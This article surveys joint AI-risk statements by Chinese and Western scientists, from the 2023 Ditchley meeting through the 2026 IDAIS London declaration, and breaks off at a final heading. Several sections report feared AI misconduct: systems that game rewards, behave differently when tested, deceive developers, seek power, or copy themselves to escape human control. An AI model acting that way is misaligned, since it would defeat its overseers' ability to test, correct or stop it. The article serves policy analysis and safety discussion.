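# Joint AI risk statements by Chinese and Western scientists

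## How joint scientific statements are meant to build trust between rivals

Since October 2023, leading AI scientists from China and Western countries have put their names to joint documents about the dangers of advanced AI. The first came from a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, where nineteen people signed a warning that uncontrolled development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, could pose unacceptable risks to humanity. A co-authored paper in *Science* followed in May 2024, and the meetings became a series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which issued its latest statement in London in April 2026. The signatories do not speak for their governments, but the hope is that their agreement can make rival governments a little less suspicious of each other.

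Four people convened the Ditchley meeting, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Stuart Russell founded the Berkeley center. Zhang Ya-Qin heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. Their standing at home matters because a statement like this has no force of its own and can have influence only through people whom officials already know and cannot easily dismiss as naive. Only four of the nineteen signatories held posts at Chinese institutions, so much of its influence in China depended on Yao and Zhang.

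*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI staff, 2023) says one purpose was to "inform intergovernmental processes", and the timing suited that aim. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first intergovernmental summit on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley Park, where China and the United States both signed a declaration on the technology's risks. South Korea and Britain hosted the follow-up in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.

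Summits like these are track-one diplomacy, or official talks between governments. Track-two diplomacy means unofficial talks between private citizens of different countries on matters that concern their governments, and track 1.5 means unofficial talks that some officials also join. Guest, Aird and Heide note in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) that track-two participants may have close links to their governments, so long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. In *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (2024), Xu and Sun observed that most participants in recent track-two talks on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals rather than scientists.

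### What a shared text could do

The most modest benefit is a common vocabulary. AI safety terms have slightly different meanings in English and Chinese (the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security). Guest and colleagues report that subtly wrong translations seem to have led American readers to misunderstand Chinese AI policy. People who draft a text together have to settle these differences line by line, and they don't always succeed. In the English version of the Ditchley statement, the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades; the Chinese version uses the firmer *jiang*, "will". For a vocabulary to build trust, both versions must mean the same thing, and people who did not draft them must adopt it. A sign of this would be regulators in both countries using a term such as "red line" (a behaviour or capability that no AI system may have)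 in the same sense.

A more ambitious idea is to create common knowledge, which in game theory means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose officials in Washington and Beijing each worry about losing control of an AI system but assume that the other side does not. Both will then avoid burdensome precautions because they expect the rival to take advantage. A public text with names from both countries can correct this mistake for everyone at once, while a private conversation corrects it only for the participants. This is one reason Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers consider publishing a readout, a short account of what participants concluded.

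A joint statement can build trust this way only if the obstacle is a mistaken belief that the other side doesn't care about safety. The statement won't slow down a government that would race ahead even if it knew its rival was frightened. Officials must also see the signatories as a fair sample of expert opinion rather than a handful of worriers. It would be good evidence that a statement had worked if advisers who used to insist that the other side doesn't care stopped saying so and cited the statement as their reason.

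Joint statements are also meant to build trust through personal ties. Governments in a dispute often suspend official talks, but a scientist in Montreal can still call a colleague in Beijing. This requires the same people to keep meeting, and governments to let them travel and talk even when relations are at their worst. One test is whether the scientists kept meeting during a period when official contact stopped, and whether anything useful passed between them.

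A joint statement can also spare governments from making the first offer in a negotiation, which shows how much they want a deal and risks a public refusal. Scientists can propose the same idea without committing anyone, and either government can adopt it later. This works only if the proposal is precise enough for an official to use and some official reads it. Similar wording in a later agreement would be weak evidence that the statement influenced it, since officials and scientists read the same papers. A draft, a set of minutes or a negotiator's testimony showing where the wording came from would be much stronger evidence.

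Finally, a signature counts for more if the other side can see that signing may harm the signer, because a signal is most believable when sending it would hurt someone who didn't mean it. Scientists who sign alongside a rival country's scientists can look as if they are consorting with an adversary, and Guest and colleagues warn that officials may take signing for unauthorised foreign policy. Chinese signatures are hard to interpret because Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections, on average, than American ones, and to face possible limits on what they can say. If Beijing quietly approved a signature, the signer risked little. The signature would then reveal more about what Beijing tolerates than about the scientist's convictions, though what Beijing tolerates might be more useful to know. A signer who lost funding or a post over the statement,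 or who backed a rule that hurt their own employer, would be evidence of real sacrifice.

Joint statements are meant to build trust mostly between scientists, who need to believe that their colleagues are sincere. Governments need to believe that other governments will keep their word even when they could gain by cheating, and scientists cannot promise that. Guest and colleagues conclude that participants should understand how little influence their counterparts may have. Otherwise, they may feel betrayed when a counterpart's institution does the opposite of what that person said in discussions.

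### The Pugwash precedent

Guest and colleagues rely most on the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs as a model. Guest's co-author Heide was also involved in the new AI dialogues, having signed the Ditchley statement and served as its press contact.

Pugwash began with a manifesto against nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London in July 1955. Its signatories, who included Albert Einstein, called on scientists to meet. Two years later, twenty-two scientists, including four from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the expense of the businessman Cyrus Eaton (Kraft and Sachse, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, 2020). Participants came by invitation and, in principle, as individuals. They were meant to pass ideas discreetly to governments through political contacts.

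Supporters link the Pugwash conferences to several treaties, especially the 1963 ban on all nuclear tests except those underground and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against incoming missiles. Rethinking Security (2025) describes Pugwash as widely credited with laying the foundations for both.

The ABM case shows most clearly how the influence could have worked. American scientists had concluded that missile defences were dangerous. A country that fears its rival's shield will build more missiles to get through it, and in a crisis a shield favours whoever strikes first, because it then has to stop only a weakened retaliation. Many Soviet scientists disagreed at first, and Pugwash helped bring the argument to them. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical, but later that year, after more informal meetings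 with Americans, he had apparently warmed to it. A group within the Soviet Academy of Sciences later confirmed the general story in a letter that Physics Today describes, recalling that American physicists had helped persuade senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and counterproductive.

Whether the idea then influenced the Soviet leadership is much harder to show. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, summarised a literature review that cites people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties who credited Pugwash directly. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, presents a 1972 report in which Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet Pugwash group, traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including both of these treaties and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The report is not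 decisive evidence, because Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support for the group, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

According to the same forum, Joseph Rotblat, one of Pugwash's founders, wrote many of the works about it. Independent historians are more careful. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, judge that the conferences arguably changed the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly. Many relevant files remain classified, and discreet talks leave few records. The outcomes credited to Pugwash also have other possible explanations. For the test ban, Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy*, examines a different unofficial go-between, an American magazine editor. On missile defence, Soviet leaders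 wanted an arms agreement and may already have doubted that the technology would work, in which case the scientists were encouraging a decision those leaders already favoured.

Governments also interfered with the scientists' work. Beijing controlled its delegation in pursuit of state interests, and in the early 1960s the US State Department forbade members of an arms-control advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, as Evangelista and colleagues relate. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks suspected it of serving Western imperialism. Eaton's funding made Pugwash easier for anticommunists to attack, because he was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960.

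Pugwash is decent evidence that scientists from hostile countries can come to trust one another and change one another's minds, but weaker evidence that this changes what states do. It is weaker still as a precedent for joint *statements*, because its participants often worked without publicity. Guest and colleagues likewise expect much of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately with their own institutions, with any published text as an extra. But at a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima, von Hippel (2025) argued in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* that politicians are more likely to listen when the public is engaged.

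Evangelista also doubts how far the lesson applies to China. Contacts between Soviet and American scientists were special because they had few other ways to meet, whereas Chinese and American contacts are far more extensive. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had, and whether Chinese leaders could act on scientific advice if the security establishment objected.

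### Advice to organisers, and the problem of leaks

Guest and colleagues base some of their advice on these problems. They recommend that organisers take money only from non-partisan sources, meet on neutral ground such as Singapore or Switzerland, and let participants repeat what they heard without revealing who said it. Organisers might also publish only some of the participants' names. Smaller working groups can help when the full meeting is stuck. Inviting third countries makes the event look less like a contest between two rivals, but it can also favour the American side, because among the ten countries that publish the most AI research, apart from the United States and China, only India is not a clear American ally. Much of this advice draws on handbooks about violent conflicts, which Guest and colleagues admit are an imperfect fit.

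Guest and colleagues also describe three ways a dialogue could do harm. Discussing how dangerous AI might become involves discussing how powerful it might become, and some listeners will conclude that their own side should build it faster. Participants may lose credibility at home for meeting the other side, which would weaken the influence of the people who care most about safety. Scientists may also share knowledge that helps the other side build more powerful systems. Guest and colleagues think this adds little risk, since researchers who want to share an insight can simply publish it.

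Security officials may be more worried, and Guest and Williams wrote *Topics for track IIs* (2024) with them in mind. They distinguish two kinds of leak. Proliferation is the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) abilities. Unintended capabilities disclosure reveals how far a country or company has already got, and even an innocent remark can cause it. If a participant mentions that a developer has begun testing its models for some dangerous skill, listeners may infer that the models are close to having it. It is unclear whether such disclosure also makes an AI race more dangerous. In one formal model that Guest and Williams cite, it does, but in a later one it does so only when a small lead greatly increases the chance of getting there first.

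Their remedy is to choose topics that participants can discuss using public information: how companies carry out risk assessments and outside audits, what each country has learned from regulating AI, where red lines should be, and what published safety research implies. Some technical work is also fairly safe to share, such as methods for detecting when a system behaves abnormally, because these methods do little to make the system more capable.

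Testing is more delicate because evaluators often have to elicit a dangerous ability from a model, through prompting or extra training, so a scientist who explains how to test for bioweapons knowledge also explains how to elicit it. Guest and Williams therefore favour sharing tests of whether a system could evade human oversight, since a rival could hardly use that ability as a weapon against another country. Even these tests might help someone build better autonomous agents. Guest and Williams also acknowledge that the discussions might be more productive if participants could describe what they have seen in unreleased systems, which the precautions discourage.

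## The 2024 Science paper and later co-authored reports

On 24 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, twenty-four academics published a short paper online, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. It explained how advanced AI could lead to disaster and what companies and governments should do about it. The twenty-four included all four conveners of the Ditchley meeting and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio. The journal *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. In its press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the University of Oxford said that governments had done too little since Bletchley.

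By then the paper had twenty-five authors, four of them at Chinese institutions. Besides Yao and Zhang, these were Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai, whom the press release lists among legal scholars and social scientists. Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's institute and Zhang is a member, so three of the four worked at the same university and had roles in the same institute. The other twenty-one authors worked in North America, Europe and Israel.

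One co-author, commenting online below *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, was pleased that leading academics from China and the West had written it without industry. The paper was written without industry only in the sense that nobody signed on behalf of a company. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley was also president of a robotics firm, and the acknowledgements in *Science* list Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia as an adviser to Google DeepMind. Clune is perhaps the closest example of a signer backing rules that would burden their own employer.

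### From rapid progress to loss of control

The authors began with how fast AI was advancing. Companies were racing to build general-purpose systems that match people at most mental work, and investment in training the leading models was tripling every year. Each year, chips were also becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, the effective effort behind a leading model was growing about tenfold a year. AI was also starting to speed up its own development by writing code and helping to design chips. The authors did not predict a date, but they wanted governments to take seriously the possibility that AI systems would outperform people in many critical areas within that decade or the next.

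They were most worried about autonomous systems, which act in the world to pursue goals. Developers train such systems partly by rewarding them, and the reward rarely captures everything they want. If people reward answers that sound right, for example, a system may learn to be convincing rather than accurate. Training also never covers every situation, so a system may behave well in training and pursue something else in a new situation. A capable system with the wrong goal could win people's trust, acquire money, influence officials or copy itself onto servers around the world to escape human intervention. It may not need to, because companies, governments and militaries may voluntarily hand over important decisions. The authors thought this could end in a large loss of life and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

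Only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and the authors argued that bigger models alone would not solve the outstanding problems. One of these problems is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Government rules were often voluntary, covered few countries, and left out military systems and systems still in development.

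Some parts of this argument are much better supported than others. The 2024 *Science* paper acknowledged that researchers had seen some of these failures only in theory or in laboratory experiments. One has since become a practical problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. But a model that recognises a test does not necessarily have goals of its own, let alone the skill to defeat every attempt to stop it. The case for acting early therefore rests on the paper's judgement that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon.

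### What the authors demanded

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which it describes as comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable. The same figure appears in IDAIS statements. "Ethical use" is broad enough that a company could count much of the work it already does.

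"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" centres its advice to governments on policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements apply if progress is fast and relax if it slows. People who disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive can still support such policies, because sceptics expect the strict requirements never to apply.

Developers would also carry the burden of proof. Before taking high-risk steps, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within limits set by governments. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already do this. Governments would employ experts to check the arguments and hold developers liable if their safety claims later proved false. Regulators would require whistleblower protections, incident reports and the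 registration of frontier systems. Outside auditors could examine a model's inner workings from the start of its development.

The paper proposed its toughest measures for exceptionally capable systems, such as those that could evade human control. It said governments "must be prepared" to license their development, restrict their autonomy in key social roles, and halt development and deployment until adequate protections are ready. The paper wanted governments to have the power to halt work, whereas an open letter of March 2023, which Bengio and Russell also signed, had called for an immediate six-month pause. Until regulations were complete, the paper called for companies to make "if-then" commitments, which are detailed promises, open to independent scrutiny, to take specific safety measures if their systems showed specific red-line capabilities.

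The *Science* paper added the automatic triggers and the safety cases. In October the authors had asked for safety standards that depend on a model's capabilities, and for regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment. They had also written that AI had no governance comparable to that of medicines or nuclear energy. By May they credited China, the United States, the European Union and Britain with useful first steps.

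### What they left out

The paper contains little about the rivalry between its authors' countries. The authors warned that companies, militaries and governments may neglect safety to gain an edge, but they addressed international races in only one sentence, which says that national institutions need to be able to facilitate international agreements and partnerships. They didn't say what an agreement should contain. They also didn't discuss American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, or verification, the methods one country could use to check another's claims without having to trust it. They wanted security strong enough to keep out state-level hackers but didn't specify which states they had in mind.

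The revisions further reduced the emphasis on rivalry. The October version said that "companies and countries" might cut corners, and that developers might neglect safety testing to win the AI race. The printed *Science* article replaced "countries" with "militaries, and governments" and dropped the remark about winning the race. The authors' manuscript of that article still said that companies, governments and militaries might have to rely on AI decisions or lose out to competitors, but in print they do so "in the name of efficiency". The article's four-page length may explain some of these cuts, but the October version had no journal page limit and was just as brief about international agreements.

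In the press release, co-author Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto compared AI to nuclear power and biological weapons, and called for countries to agree on restrictions and share information to monitor compliance. The text that all twenty-five authors signed contains nothing so specific.

### What a signature commits an author to

The paper's listed authors did not necessarily approve every word. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, approved the manuscript after peer review but died in March 2024, before the journal's last edits. The question of whether he should still be listed came up after JanB (2024) announced the publication in *Paper in Science*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. A reply on the authors' behalf under the post defended the decision to list him. As far as its writer could remember, the other authors hadn't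 had another chance to approve the final edits either.

There is no sign that anyone objected to the result, but the remark suggests that the paper was not negotiated line by line like a diplomatic text. Yao's and Xue's signatures are good evidence that they accepted the main argument and demands, but weak evidence that either considered the wording of a phrase like "in the name of efficiency". Authors also had their own reasons for signing. Abbeel, who had avoided earlier open letters, told TIME that the cautiously optimistic tone of the October version suited him better.

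Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management published the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues in English and Chinese together, and the two versions do not always match. The Chinese translation keeps the warning about human extinction, the one-third spending demand and the references to militaries. But it omits whistleblower protections and incident reporting from the list of things regulators should require. Governments must be ready to "manage" the most capable systems, rather than "license" them as in the English. The translation also drops the "should" from the statement that regulators "can and should" insist on access for outside auditors.

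The translator may well have cut the mention of whistleblowers out of political caution, but haste is at least as likely, because harmless phrases are missing too, including one about giving companies an incentive to invest in safety. The translation also uses two terms for "safety case", *anquan lunzheng* (safety argument) and *anquan anli* (a safety case in the sense of an example). This inconsistency makes the text less useful for creating a common vocabulary, if that is a purpose of joint texts.

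### Reception

English-language publicity did little to make it common knowledge that the paper was Chinese as well as Western. Oxford's press release named Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao, but all eight authors it quoted worked outside China. TIME's report on the October version named none of the four, so a reader in Washington could have finished it without learning that Chinese scientists shared the fears it described.

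TIME also judged that the recommendations were not new, since they closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey of experts. This is a fair description but only a mild criticism, because a joint statement is newsworthy mostly for who agrees with it.

A more substantial objection, raised by some developers and commentators, was that licensing would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio called this "completely false", because only developers of the largest and most capable models would need a licence. Russell pointed out that tens of thousands of cafés and restaurants open every year, although sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do. Bengio's answer works for small firms that build small models, but a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders would face the same requirements as they do with less money. Russell's comparison is also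 limited, because a safety case for a frontier model costs much more than a café's licence.

By May 2026 the Scopus database listed 232 citations of Bengio and colleagues, though a citation count doesn't measure how many of those who cited the paper agreed with it, or whether any official read it. In a release carried as Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* (2024), the journal's publisher described the article as a Policy Forum, a format for arguing about policy rather than reporting new research.

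*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found plenty of media criticism of the case for AI existential risk, but hardly any academic work that developed this criticism rigorously. A common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. The *Science* paper had already argued that present and future harms often have similar causes and remedies. Other critics think the danger is imaginary. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has bluntly dismissed such fears. Nobody known for that view signed the *Science* paper, so the "consensus" advertised in its press release came from people who were already worried rather than from a fair sample of the field.

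### The Singapore Consensus

Several of the same people then produced a less contentious kind of document. In April 2025 the government of Singapore hosted a conference on global priorities for AI safety research, and the participants published their conclusions as the Singapore Consensus. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a revised edition in July. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe it as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

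Chinese participants had a larger part in this report than in the *Science* paper. Five of the fourteen steering committee members came from Chinese organisations: Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. Tse's colleague Oskar Galeev was a lead writer alongside Stephen Casper of Harvard and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge, who had also co-written the *Science* paper. The contributors included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The process was closer to track 1.5 than to track two because officials from Singapore, Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea also took part, though no American government agency is listed.

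The document could bring together so many competitors because it commits them to very little. The writers started with research proposals from existing reports, circulated a draft to everyone attending, and revised it over several rounds to bring out the points of broad agreement. Contributors took part as individuals, and being listed commits them to less than signing a consensus statement, which would mean endorsing the whole text. For example, a company can agree that the world needs better tests for dangerous cyber abilities without promising to delay a product that fails one.

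The 2026 edition covers four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after deployment, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. The writers gave resilience its own section because of a growing number of real incidents. They also gave more attention to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and estimated that these were 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

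Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals can share much of this research without losing much competitive advantage, just as Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but collaborate on safety information. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could turn out to be a large one. Their agenda also includes mechanisms built into hardware, a subject missing from the *Science* paper, that would let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing secrets. Scientists from rival countries can easily agree that this deserves study. It would be harder to get Washington and Beijing to accept such devices in their own data centres, and Casper and Mindermann don't ask them to.

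Even so, the writers include some policy points in the executive summary. They say that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers, and that world leaders would benefit from agreeing to share information.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to create a common body of evidence about advanced AI. Bengio chaired the first edition, published in January 2025, and the second, published in February 2026. More than a hundred experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The writers had full control over its content but made no specific policy recommendations.

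This was a much more Western production than the Singapore Consensus. The British government's AI Security Institute and Bengio's own institute in Montreal supplied the secretariat. Yao and Zhang were two of the twenty-four senior advisers. Of the more than thirty writers, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI worked for a Chinese organisation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the text, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list no Chinese AI company among the reviewers.

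China's government supported the *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2025, the expert panel advising Bengio included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee and a Commerce Department lawyer as America's. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member. The countries included China and Britain but not the United States. According to Bengio, the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It remains unclear whether they disliked the contents or were withdrawing from international projects in general.

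By backing the report, China showed that it was willing to take part in an assessment that devotes a chapter to loss of control, but it did not accept any particular conclusion about how likely that is. Xu (2026), writing in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, correctly named China among the countries that had nominated or supported the experts. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and according to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments, the writers or even Bengio.

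Because nobody had to endorse a policy, the report could include people who would not have signed the *Science* paper. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually. Including such a range of views made the report less definite, most clearly about when to act. In *Science*, Bengio and his co-authors had argued that preparing too early was a much smaller mistake than preparing too late. The 2026 report presents the same question as an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too soon may lock in measures that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The writers leave the choice to policymakers.

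The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel with a wider membership. The General Assembly appointed its forty members in February 2026. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reports that two are from China and two from the United States. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first findings in July also covered child safety, human rights and the economy. The panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. In the accompanying press release, Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

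## The five statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists who attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety have signed a consensus statement at each of their five meetings so far. Most of each statement consists of demands on governments and AI developers, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* leaves policy to governments.

### How a meeting produces a text

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the Ditchley meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that now runs the series. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide is also a co-author of the handbook for organisers by Guest and colleagues.

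Some of the money comes from American foundations. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's work on AI policy, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. The forum says it accepts no money from corporate AI labs. A sceptic can still object that Open Philanthropy agreed with the conclusions in advance, since work on the risks of advanced AI is one of the main causes it funds.

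Each meeting also has local partners. In Beijing the partner was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation that also builds leading AI models. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted the Venice meeting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads, hosted the Shanghai meeting, and in London the forum worked with Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Two of the meetings were in China and three in countries allied with the United States. None took place in Singapore or Switzerland, the handbook's examples of neutral ground.

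The statements are drafted quickly. In Beijing the participants discussed research and regulation on 10 March 2024 and had a statement by the end of the day. The organisers probably arrived with a draft, since one day is very little time for two dozen people to agree on a text in two languages. On the second day the participants presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but doesn't name or quote them.

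*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the Venice participants spent the first half of the meeting on the statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. The organisers say the Shanghai participants also took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. These sessions are closer to track 1.5 than to track two. The London meeting may have been different. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes three days of drafting and discussion and mentions no meeting with officials.

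### Who signs

The four conveners, Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, have signed all five statements. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed the first four. Geoffrey Hinton, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, joined in Beijing and signed again in Venice and Shanghai. Having the same people return helps them trust one another, but it also means that the statements are not independent samples of expert opinion. Safe AI Forum staff also sign, and four of them did so in Venice.

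Only four of the nineteen signatories at Ditchley worked at Chinese institutions, compared with more than half in Beijing and nearly half in Shanghai. Some of the signatories from Chinese institutions are close to the state, including two of the Shanghai signatories, who work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that helps to write China's AI standards. Officials from other countries have signed too, including, in Venice, a senior member of Singapore's digital regulator. No serving American official signed any of the first four statements.

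Chinese companies appear more often among the signatories than American ones. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the start-up StepFun signed in Shanghai. The only signatories of the first four statements from leading American developers were Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed twice, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who runs the Center for AI Safety. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei or DeepSeek signed. Employees of several of these companies contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which asks much less of the companies.

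Prominent sceptics have not signed either, including Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, although Narayanan and Kapoor did work on the *International AI Safety Report*. This follows from how participants are chosen, since Guest and colleagues advise organisers of such meetings to pick people who are keen to improve AI safety and will engage constructively. Choosing participants this way makes agreement easier to reach and less surprising. The Chinese signatories may also represent only one camp in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a group of Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" who have long warned about catastrophic AI risks, and the description fits Yao, Xue and Zhang well.

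### What they asked for

| Meeting | Main worry | Main demands | Money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley), October 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, existential risk | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, red lines that trigger a shutdown | One third of AI R&D |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic or existential risk | Five red lines, market access tied to compliance, international enforcement | At least one third of AI R&D |
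| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe that could come at any time | Emergency agreements, safety cases, verification research | A "significant fraction" of AI R&D |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people and escapes control | Safety tests, verifiable global red lines, research on safe design | Investment in safe design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Testing before release, access controls, sharing of threat information | Sustained public funding, no figure |

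The signatories at Ditchley wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. IDAIS (2023) also called for red lines that would force the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, but it did not specify the red lines or explain how anyone could shut down copies of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

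The Beijing signatories supplied the missing list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
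- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The list prohibits both abilities and behaviour. A system breaks the rule on cyberattacks if it is able to carry one out, but it breaks the rule on power only if it acts. Abilities are easier to test in advance but harder to forbid, because a program that can find security flaws to fix them can usually also find them to exploit them. For enforcement, the signatories wanted countries to be allowed to sell AI abroad only if their own rules met global standards, as confirmed by an international audit.

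IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, proposes an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopt minimum measures, such as registering models and setting tripwires. Developers would have to submit a safety case before deploying a model above a certain threshold. Governments would also fund research on verification, first to check what companies claim and later, perhaps, what other governments claim. The signatories asked states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their wider rivalry over AI.

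Much of the Shanghai statement repeats this, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* acknowledges, even though Concordia's chief executive signed the statement. Earlier statements had placed the worst dangers mostly in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". NetEase reported that they asked for outside tests before release, a way to switch systems off at any time and a permanent global oversight body.

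Publicity has tended to present each statement as a first. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* calls the Shanghai text the first global call to keep AI under human control, although the Ditchley signatories had made the same demand almost two years earlier. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in a magazine linked to the Venice host, likewise describes the third statement as a "first-ever consensus" between scientists from East and West.

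The London meeting, from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt more narrowly with terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI to attack computer systems or design pathogens. The full text appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories wanted trusted defenders to get new models early so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. For biology, they wanted developers of open-weight models to remove dangerous material from the training data, and governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

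### Could a regulator apply a red line?

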